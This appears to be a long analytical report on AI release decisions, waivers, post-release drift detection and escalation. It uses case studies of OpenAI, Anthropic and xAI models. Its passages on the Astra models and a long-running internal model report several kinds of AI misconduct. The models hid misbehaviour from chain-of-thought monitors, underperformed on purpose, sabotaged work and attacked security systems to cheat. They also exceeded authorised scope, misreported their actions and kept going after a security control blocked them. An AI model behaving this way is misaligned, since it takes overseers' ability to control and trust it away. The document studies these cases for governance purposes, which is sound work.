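A claimants' representative might therefore insist that every version in use stay within 0.1%. That person would reject a mixture that sent even 1% of sessions to A, whereas Choo and colleagues assume that parties judge a mixture by its average. The product owner would still reject B alone, so no mixture could satisfy everyone.

It is reasonable to average the completion rate across versions but apply the filing limit to each version separately. A claimant whose task B fails to complete may get A next time, but a second session can't undo a false declaration. The company might do better to build a third version, in which A gives the advice and B files the form, though it would have to test whether the handover caused new mistakes.

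### Hard limits, scores and warnings

Many organisations combine their measures into one score, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose the benefits company gives an assistant one point for each percentage point of tasks completed and subtracts one for each 0.01 percentage points of unauthorised filing. An assistant exactly at both limits would score 85 − 10 = 75. A would score 92 − 14 = 78 and B 80 − 2 = 78, so both would beat 75 even though A breaks the filing limit and B breaks the completion limit.

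*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes "hard blocks" to prevent this. An agent that fails a non-negotiable requirement, such as a critical safety test, can't get a positive verdict, however good its average is. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) writes the same rule as a formula, in which a release must pass every hard gate and reach a minimum quality score.

Scores are still useful for choosing between versions that have passed, but the choice can depend on the weights. In the bank project that Ali and colleagues describe, Llama 4 beat Gemini 2.5 2.59 to 2.45 when every measure counted equally. When the researchers gave more weight to citing sources accurately and avoiding unsupported statements, Gemini won 2.62 to 2.37. They recommend fixing the weights before anyone sees the results, and cap each measure's contribution so that one excellent result can't make up for several poor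 ones.

Some measures are worth watching but too unreliable to stop a release. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes software that an IT consulting firm uses to assess AI systems that answer questions from a client's documents. Each measure has one of three modes. A failure in "block" mode stops the release, a failure in "review" mode sends it to a person, and a failure in "observe" mode only appears in the report. Certain failures, such as exposing personal data, always block the release, even if someone sets them to "observe" by mistake. Missing evidence never counts as a pass, so if a test didn't run, the software refers the case to a person or marks it "not evaluable".

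In "block" mode, one blocked case stops the whole release. This makes sense for leaks of personal data in a test of a few hundred cases, but it would be too strict for the benefits assistant, which can file 12 unauthorised forms in 20,000 test sessions and still pass. The company would have to apply "block" mode to the rate of unauthorised forms instead of to each form.

AI graders normally start in "review" mode because their verdicts can be unreliable. Zeloni and colleagues tested two models on spotting answers that the source documents didn't support. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, the cheaper model would rank them correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though its output was always well formed and its explanations were plausible. The stronger model managed 78% overall, but only 62% on legal contracts. A grader can move to "block" mode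 only after its verdicts have been compared with human judgements in the same field, preferably on at least 100 cases. The benefits company could do the same with its test for wrong entitlement advice, with welfare advisers checking the grader's verdicts.

A stricter release gate can also hold back new versions that are no worse than the old ones. Zeloni and colleagues simulated comparisons between old and new versions, using 200 test cases for each. When the new version was five percentage points worse, the software's stricter setting released it 22% of the time, compared with 29% for a simple comparison of pass rates. But when nothing had changed, the stricter setting held back 24% of new versions, compared with 18% for the simple comparison. With only 20 test cases, the stricter setting held back almost half of the unchanged versions.

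### When signatories rely on each other

Requiring several signatures is meant to make bad releases rarer, but it can also make each signatory less careful. In a 1985 draft of their article, Sah and Stiglitz showed that reviewers who must all approve a project will sensibly apply a lower standard than reviewers who can each approve it alone, because they know someone else will check the project.

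Adding a second reviewer can make review worse if both become less careful. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of bad models let through only 4%. If each relaxes and catches only 50%, they let through 25%, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss. Reviewers may also not be independent. If they all read the same test report, one mistake in it can mislead them all. Something like this may have happened at Meta, where several departments approved the rules that let chatbots flirt with children.

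A company can reduce the problem by making each signatory responsible for a particular failure and having them decide before they see anyone else's verdict. It could also measure how careful signatories are by putting a false figure in a test report and seeing who notices, as long as it told them about the figure before anyone released the model. Ali and colleagues propose a similar test for human reviewers, which involves planting known defects in the work they check and counting how many they find. They expect reviewers to catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent, well-cited drafts, and to get worse as errors become rarer, but they haven't tested this yet.

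## How the decision is made: one release passed, one made conditional, one held back

OpenAI has publicly explained three recent release decisions. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards and restrictions, and later that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company has been most open about the GPT-4o update, which it regrets.

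### GPT-4o: good scores and a bad feeling

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using people's feedback and the chatbot's memory. A week after the launch, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model flatter users. For example, the training on thumbs-up ratings weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

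Before the launch, the only sign of trouble was that expert testers felt something was off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, a risk OpenAI staff had been discussing for a while, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. People tend to reward agreement, so the model was likely to score better if it flattered them more.

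No written limit prevented the release. OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework ten days earlier, but the framework covers a small update only if the update might take the model past a capability threshold, and flattery isn't one of the risks it tracks. The decision was therefore made in the ordinary launch review, where OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions. It chose the results, mainly because users had liked the update. The company's account uses "we" throughout, so it is unclear who made the choice.

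The choice was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every hunch would release very little. But OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers' earlier hunches were right, which would show how much weight this one deserved. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle, so it would have lost little by spending another week asking the testers for examples and building a test from them.

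After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised that such problems could block future launches, but it did not publish how much flattery would block one. It also did not disclose how many users had tried the new version, how strongly they preferred it, or how many testers had objected.

### GPT-6 Astra: a dangerous ability with stronger safeguards

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra started from evidence of danger. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a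 broad goal.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra qualified. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

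OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, as an earlier model had done in the Hugging Face breach. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

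These improvements are large, but it is hard to tell whether they are enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would probably get past Astra's refusals within eight tries. The other safeguards, such as request-screening software and monitoring of suspicious accounts, would have to catch what the model let through. OpenAI didn't say in its September 1 post how many cheating tests it ran. Zero attempts in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%, while zero in 1,000 would lower that limit to about 0.3%.

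The Preparedness Framework requires a Critical model's safeguards to meet a "Critical standard", but its appendix describes safeguards only for the lower level, High. The company therefore had to work out the Critical standard while Astra's release was pending. It delayed the release for several weeks and then concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

Nobody outside OpenAI can check that conclusion against a limit, because neither the September 1 post nor the safety overview gives the refusal rate Astra had to reach or the number of flags that would have been too many. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, called the new structure more sensible than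 the old one. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be, and concluded that the framework therefore wasn't much of a commitment.

One result counted against release. Although Astra seemed less likely to misbehave, it also seemed better at hiding misbehaviour. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer or act. It found that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

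OpenAI's framework lets strong evidence of alignment make up for weaker monitoring. To show that a model won't cause severe harm on its own, the company can rely on one or more of several claims, such as that the model is well aligned or that monitoring would catch it. But a model that can hide its intentions from a monitor may also be able to hide them in an alignment test. OpenAI says it found the problem mostly by ordering the model to evade monitoring, and that it is still investigating.

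OpenAI has not disclosed any internal objection to the release. Neither announcement gives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or names the person who made the decision. OpenAI seems to have chosen the earlier delay itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration about it.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, but restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities and added monitoring that can stop it mid-task.

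### GPT-6.1 Astra: worse than the model before it

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch, and the company confirmed it later that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

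Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what people had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. Ray adds that the model would go beyond the original request without asking for further directions.

These failures are worse together. If an assistant deletes the wrong files and admits it, the user can restore them from a backup, but a user who gets a false report may not find out until the backup is gone.

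The first failure may also be closely tied to what made the model attractive. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, Beaumont (2026) reported Jain's explanation that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when blocked will finish more tasks, but it is also more likely to get round a deliberate restriction.

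According to Beaumont, OpenAI's own researchers had voiced concerns. They had two test results in 2026, whereas the GPT-4o testers who raised concerns in 2025 had only an impression. OpenAI had also promised after GPT-4o to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and the Hugging Face breach had since shown what a model that exceeds its task can do. Any of these may explain why the objection succeeded this time.

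OpenAI did not say which rule the model had broken. Jain's comparison suggests a limit relative to the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned to date. GPT-6.1 could therefore have behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol and still failed. OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1's scores, the size of the decline, or how large a decline it would have accepted.

The framework promises published test results only for major deployments, so the public can learn less about a model OpenAI holds back than about one it releases. It is also unclear whether holding back GPT-6.1 was a veto in the strict sense, since nobody has said publicly that an executive wanted to release it and was overruled. Accounts of the outcome differed at first, with Ray reporting that OpenAI would not release the model and Beaumont describing a delay. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2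 Astra, in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI's handling of the decision supports this argument, because the company confirmed it only after a newspaper had reported it and hasn't published the evidence behind it. If OpenAI had decided that the same scores were good enough, outsiders would have had no limit to hold it to.

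| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for release | Good automated tests and a popular user trial | More refusals and less misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol | More persistence in completing tasks |
| Evidence against | Some testers' impressions | Critical hacking ability and reasoning that is harder to monitor | Worse results on staying within scope and honest reporting |
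| Known objectors | Some expert testers | None | OpenAI researchers |
| Rule | Ordinary launch review | Preparedness Framework, Critical level | Unstated, but apparently a comparison with the previous model |
| Who decided | Unnamed | Unnamed; the chief executive or a designee under the framework | Unnamed |
| Outcome | Released, then withdrawn within days | Released with restrictions | Held back |
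| Missing from OpenAI's explanation | Size of the trial and number of objectors | Limits the safeguards had to meet | Scores and limit |

### Waivers

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back, but a company whose model fails a release gate has other options. The most direct is a waiver, a recorded decision to release the model anyway. OpenAI's framework has no procedure by that name, and the closest equivalent is the chief executive's power to accept residual risk.

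An executive who accepts residual risk only has to judge that the remaining danger is tolerable. This is easier than granting a waiver, which requires admitting that the model missed a particular limit and explaining why that doesn't matter. A company needs a waiver only if it has set a limit. OpenAI called Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on hacking requests sufficient, but it could have said the same of 80% without contradicting any number in its framework.

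Waivers can become routine, as they did at NASA. In 1985, after hot gas had damaged seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, a manager made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then repeatedly waived it. In January 1986 the seals failed on the shuttle Challenger, and all seven people on board died. The presidential commission on the accident found that there had been six waivers in a row before that flight, and that senior officials in the launch review had known about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Each safe return probably made the next waiver seem more reasonable, although the seals were no safer.

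A company can guard against this by giving every waiver an end date and sending it to someone more senior than the requester. If a team asks for a second waiver for the same gate, the company should find out whether the limit is too strict or the model has a lasting defect. A waiver is still better than quietly ignoring the limit, because it records a name and a reason that others can question later.

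### Narrower access

A company can also release a model to fewer people. OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. It gave accounts it considered higher risk a version that refuses more requests. OpenAI limited the first phase of the wider release to businesses so that they could fix security flaws, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

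Restricting access works well when the danger depends on who is using the model. A bank's security team and a criminal gang may ask Astra for the same attack, but only the gang will use it to steal. Restricting access helps much less when a model exceeds its instructions, because the model can do that even for an honest customer. So restricted access suited Astra's hacking skills, but probably would not have solved the problem with GPT-6.1.

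The restrictions can also disrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might flag ordinary work as misuse, even when it is unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if software is calling the model through the API, the task stops.

A company can bypass the gate if it starts with a restricted release and later widens access without testing again. The evidence that justified giving Astra's hacking tools to a few testers does not show that thousands of defenders will all be trustworthy, or that nobody will steal their accounts.

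### Changing what the rule means

Sometimes a company keeps the wording of its rule but interprets it more leniently. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that OpenAI had apparently released the model without the safeguards its framework required against a model going rogue. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had clarified that it intended to require the extra safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

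Both sides can find support in the Preparedness Framework. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of models with High hacking ability. The requirement does not mention autonomy, so a reader who looked up only what the company had to do would reach the Midas Project's conclusion. But the next column of the same table describes the risk that models with both hacking ability and autonomy might get past OpenAI's controls. OpenAI's reading makes sense if the safeguards are meant to address that risk.

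The timing makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. The company published its clarification alongside a model whose release complied with its framework only under that reading, and California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks. If OpenAI had explained the wording six months earlier, the Midas Project could still have called the rule too weak, but it would have had less reason to accuse the company of breaking it.

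### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

Under the clause described earlier, OpenAI can also relax its safeguards when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as the framework came out.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards do little good if attackers can use another model. Suppose 1,000 people want an AI model's help with a serious cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 990 of them. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 990 could use it instead. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent almost no attacks, while still inconveniencing legitimate users.

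The argument is much weaker if some attackers don't switch. Suppose a third would give up instead, perhaps because they don't know about the other model or can't access it. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards so that they stopped only 900 attackers, 90 more would get through, and 30 of those would otherwise have given up. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if this does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. It hasn't said whether 30 extra attackers would be a meaningful increase, and it would have to guess how many would switch.

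OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. If two companies both made that promise, neither could undercut the other, so the danger comes from a rival that hasn't made it.

OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, which is probably the best protection in the clause. But when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether any model's safeguards are sufficient, the framework has it consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group could accept a weaker safeguard because similar models are already available, and the text doesn't clearly require OpenAI to announce this as an adjustment. In its September accounts of Astra, OpenAI doesn't mention using the clause, but it also doesn't disclose how much other companies' models affected the judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

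### Rewriting the framework as Astra approached the limit

On August 18, 2026, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treated this as an admission that the rules were outdated. Constantin noted that most of the framework dated from December 2023.

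OpenAI released Astra under its existing framework, and the changes it described in August were stricter. That sequence doesn't fit well with the suspicion that OpenAI was rewriting the rules to let Astra through. The company began to require more evidence of good behaviour throughout training and to monitor more of its internal work. It estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios reported that OpenAI also planned to introduce safeguards earlier in development.

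The framework had no written standard for Critical safeguards, so OpenAI decided what was sufficient after learning what Astra could do and how well its safeguards worked. It may have chosen a demanding standard, but it could also have chosen one it knew Astra would meet. OpenAI could have prevented this doubt by publishing the standard in 2025, when none of its models was close to needing it.

OpenAI was also changing its practice faster than its written rules. On September 28, the day it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1, it published its early guidelines for training and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. Staff can follow stricter rules before the company finishes writing them up, but until then an employee or regulator who thinks the company has broken one has little written text to cite.

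### Justified and convenient revisions

OpenAI is right in its general defence that safety rules have to change as people learn more. Before 2025, the company judged safeguards partly by retesting a model's dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched on. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI called this approach flawed and replaced it with a closer look at each safeguard. The old method could make a weak safeguard look strong, because a model that refuses every question in a standard test may still answer someone who has found the right trick.

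A good test of a revision is whether the company would have made it if the model waiting for release had passed. Dropping the flawed test makes sense regardless of any model's score. The clarification for GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to defend, because OpenAI might have had no reason to publish it without that model. OpenAI's 2025 decision to stop tracking persuasion falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, but it set out those criteria in the same revision.

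Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month it gave staff the first version of Claude Mythos Preview. The timing may raise suspicion that the company was removing an obstacle to a launch, but it doesn't settle the matter, and Anthropic then decided against general release. The company said it dropped the commitment because of competition from less careful developers. That reason may be sound, but it differs from discovering that a test doesn't work, because a company could give it at any time and will usually be most tempted to do so when a pause is about to become expensive.

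A company can make revisions to its release rules easier to trust by testing any model awaiting release against both the old rule and the new one and publishing the results. If the model passes both, the revision did not decide the release. If it fails the old rule and passes the new one, the company should record the release as a waiver and defend it as one, which it can do honestly when the old rule was plainly wrong. Stricter rules can take effect immediately because rushing them risks delaying a release, a less serious mistake than loosening a rule too quickly and releasing a dangerous model.

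At OpenAI, leadership decides on both releases and revisions to the framework, so an executive who wants to launch a model that has missed a limit can either accept the risk or change the limit. OpenAI could prevent executives from changing the limit on their own by requiring the board's safety committee to approve any revision that would clear a model awaiting release.

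## How changes in behaviour after release are detected and escalated

A company approves the version of a system that its testers saw, then keeps changing the system. Staff edit the model's instructions, add tools and replace the underlying software, while new users bring new requests. The benefits assistant could pass every gate in March and exceed a limit by June without anyone making a second release decision. Engineers call this movement away from approved behaviour "drift".

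### Why an approved system starts to behave differently

Suppose that when the company approved the assistant, it filed an unauthorised form in 0.05% of sessions, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the limit. All the failures come from the 5% of sessions with ambiguous messages, where the assistant files without permission 1% of the time. Then a charity starts recommending the assistant to people who struggle with official letters, and the ambiguous share rises to 10%. The overall failure rate doubles to 0.1%, although nobody has changed the assistant.

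Small edits can have the same effect. A product owner who wants shorter chats might add an instruction not to repeat questions, and the assistant might then stop asking claimants to approve the final form. A new tool that reads payslips could lead the assistant to correct someone's income after they had approved the figures. Either change looks too minor for another release review, and a team might make several such changes in a week.

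Longer tasks can also change behaviour. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so a customer who moves from ten-minute tasks to overnight ones may see failures that did not appear in short tests.

Even the serving software, which runs a model on the company's computers and sends requests to it, can change the model's behaviour. Users never see this software, and safety reviewers may not consider it part of what they approved.

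### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

In August and early September 2025, Claude gave some people worse answers because of three faults in Anthropic's serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail.

The earliest fault began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers meant for much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because a person's next message was likely to go to the same server as the last.

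Another fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On September 2, Anthropic reversed the change that caused it.

The last fault was the hardest to find. A model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and choosing among the most likely. Anthropic used a shortcut to find those words quickly, but under some conditions it returned completely wrong results. An old workaround hid this problem until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The same question could then get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and the fault could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. They reversed the change for two models that showed signs of the fault. They also reversed it for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the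 fault there.

Users had been complaining since early August. Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating only late in the month. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other, and when complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase to that day's traffic change. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

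A fault like the earliest one would be hard to see in the benefits assistant's totals. If it affected 0.8% of 20,000 weekly sessions, or 160, and the assistant filed without permission in 2% of those, the company would see about 3 unauthorised forms on top of the usual 10. Claimants in the affected sessions would face 40 times the approved risk, but even without the fault, about one week in five would have 13 or more unauthorised forms.

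Anthropic responded by building tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. It can't rely on tests alone, so it also asked users to keep reporting problems.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced the explanation from xAI, Grok's developer. xAI said that early on May 14 someone had edited Grok's standing instructions to make it give a particular response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review of such edits. It did not name the person.

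xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that the company had already blamed an employee for a similar unauthorised change in February.

In July 2025, Grok posted hateful replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot. That was mid-afternoon on July 8, but staff had noticed the replies that morning, according to a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced.

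xAI did not blame the July update on anyone bypassing review, so tighter control over who may edit the instructions might not have prevented it. Reading the instructions might not have helped much either. When staff experimented to find which lines were responsible, one of the culprits told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which in a hateful thread meant more hate. A reviewer could easily approve both lines. The danger would be clearer from a test in which Grok answered a few hundred real threads, some of them unpleasant, using the exact text the model would receive after the update.

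### How high to set an alarm

The benefits company can watch for drift by counting unauthorised forms each week. With 20,000 sessions at the approved rate of 0.05%, it expects 10. The actual count will vary even if nothing has changed. If the failures are independent, the probability of exactly k of them in a week follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−10) × 10^k / k!

The probability of 20 or more forms in a week is about 0.35%, so an alarm set at 20 would sound falsely about once every 290 weeks, or five and a half years.

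The same alarm is slow to catch a real problem. If the rate doubles to 0.1%, the company expects 20 forms a week, but the count reaches 20 in only about 53% of weeks. The alarm has a 10% chance of not going off for three weeks in a row. Lowering the threshold to 16 would catch a doubled rate in about 84% of weeks, but it would also cause a false alarm roughly every 20 weeks.

The better threshold depends partly on how often the rate really changes. If it doubles about once every two years, an alarm at 20 would give about three real warnings and one false one over 290 weeks, while an alarm at 16 would give the same three real warnings and about 14 false ones. Staff who have found nothing wrong five times out of six will probably investigate the next alarm less carefully, and may miss a real change.

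The company also shouldn't wait a week to notice a sudden fault. It expects only 1 or 2 unauthorised forms a day, so it could add a second alarm that sounds when the count reaches 7 in one day. If sessions are spread evenly through the week, this alarm would sound falsely about once every four years and would catch a tenfold increase on the first day about 99% of the time.

These figures assume that the company finds every unauthorised form. If the graders checking live conversations catch only 80%, they will record about 16 a week when the true number is 20, and the chance of triggering an alarm set at 20 falls from 53% to 19%. The company should set the alarm using the number its graders normally record.

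Separate counts for each server type or group of claimants would help detect faults that affect only a few people. But every extra count adds to the chance of a false alarm. With 20 alarms, each as reliable as the weekly one, the company would get a false alarm about every 14 weeks.

### Adding up small excesses

An alarm that looks at one week at a time ignores a run of slightly bad weeks. Factories have used another method, the cumulative-sum chart, since the 1950s. Each week the benefits company adds the number of unauthorised forms to a running total and subtracts 13, a figure somewhat above the expected 10. If the total falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 9:

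new total = max(0, old total + this week's forms − 13)

Suppose the weekly counts are 15, 16, 12, 17 and 16. All are below 20, so the weekly alarm never sounds. The running total is 2, 5, 4, 8 and then 11, which sets off its alarm in the fifth week.

The table shows how long each method takes on average to raise an alarm, starting from a total of zero:

| True rate | Expected forms a week | Alarm at 20 in one week | Cumulative-sum chart |
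|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05%, as approved | 10 | 290 weeks | 380 weeks |
| 0.075% | 15 | 8 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 0.1%, at the limit | 20 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |

The chart detects the smaller increase sooner and gives fewer false alarms. It is no faster at detecting a doubling, which a single week's count shows fairly well.

An alarm at 0.075% means that the assistant has probably stopped behaving like the one the company approved. The assistant is still within its limit, so the alarm isn't a reason to fail it, but it gives staff time to find out what changed before the assistant reaches the limit.

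Neither method would detect wrong advice about entitlement, because nobody counts it in live use. The company could rerun its test with invented claimants on the live assistant every week. This would catch faults in the serving software and, if the advisers kept their answers up to date, advice that was wrong because the benefit rules had changed.

### From the alarm to someone who can act

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. An escalation ladder sets out in advance who deals with a problem, when they must pass it up, and who gets it next.

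At the benefits company, the alarm would first go to an engineer on duty for triage, a quick check of whether the problem is real and how urgent it is. The engineer would read the conversations behind the count and check whether the number of sessions has jumped or someone has changed the grader. Rerunning the original test sessions would help find the cause. If the assistant now fails more of them, something in the system has changed. If its results are the same, the change is more likely to be in who uses it and how.

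The engineer then gives the problem a severity level, which determines who acts and how soon:

| Severity | Example | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 forms in a week, with no cause found | The engineer warns the product owner and watches the daily count | A week |
| Medium | A new instruction has doubled the rate, but the company can still withdraw the forms | The duty manager restores the old instruction | The same day |
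| High | The assistant files forms that claimants have refused to approve | The duty manager switches off filing and alerts the chief executive | An hour |

The duty manager has to be a named person who can act without permission, and someone else must hold the same power when that person is asleep. If pausing the assistant requires a meeting, gathering people will take hours. At twice the approved rate, the assistant would file about 3 unauthorised forms a day instead of 1 or 2, while shutting down the whole assistant for a day would turn away almost 2,900 sessions. It is therefore reasonable to investigate for a few hours before pausing it. At ten times the approved rate, it would file about 14 unauthorised forms a day, so the manager should stop it from filing immediately and investigate afterwards.

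The manager could shut down only part of the service and let the assistant go on giving advice and filling in forms for claimants to send themselves. Some claimants would miss a deadline, but far fewer than if the whole service shut down.

Afterwards the problem should go back to the people who approved the release. A duty manager can make the system safer but shouldn't be able to accept a higher risk on the company's behalf. This matters most when the company has made no change that it could reverse. If the failure rate doubled because the charity had sent new claimants, the previous version would probably fail just as often. The safety and legal teams and the product owner would then have to decide whether to improve the assistant, restrict it, or run it at the edge of its limit, which amounts to a release decision.

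OpenAI has a similar incident response plan, summarised in its governance framework. The summary lists automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators and the press among the ways the company may learn of a problem. Staff then decide whether the problem counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams, which investigate the cause and contain the damage. The summary does not define the severity levels or name who can order a pause, so outsiders can't tell how serious a problem would have to be before OpenAI withdrew a model.

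OpenAI has published more about monitoring work inside the company. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of automated monitoring, starting with probes of a model's internal activity and ending with a human response. Under the rule described earlier, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alarm is false. They can now do this through a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also stops the output if it goes down itself. That automatic stop would be harder to justify for the benefits assistant, because a monitoring failure would also cut off claimants.

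Employees can notice problems that no metric tracks, so they need their own way to escalate them. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved, for example by concealing mistakes or seeking access they had not been given. The earliest happened in October 2025. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any OpenAI employee may now flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. Anyone who thinks the company should disclose an incident, and is overruled, can take it to senior leadership, but this process does not give them the power to stop the model.

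### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI went through most of these steps in 2026 with a model built to work alone for very long periods, which it had given to some staff under monitoring. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user. In one case it posted results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. In another, it tried to get other systems' private answers to a problem, and continued after a security control had blocked it.

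OpenAI's existing controls mainly checked one action at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence if each step seemed acceptable. After pausing access, the company added the new tests and the whole-task monitor described earlier, and trained the model to retain instructions for longer. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user.

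OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access, and reported on July 20 that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

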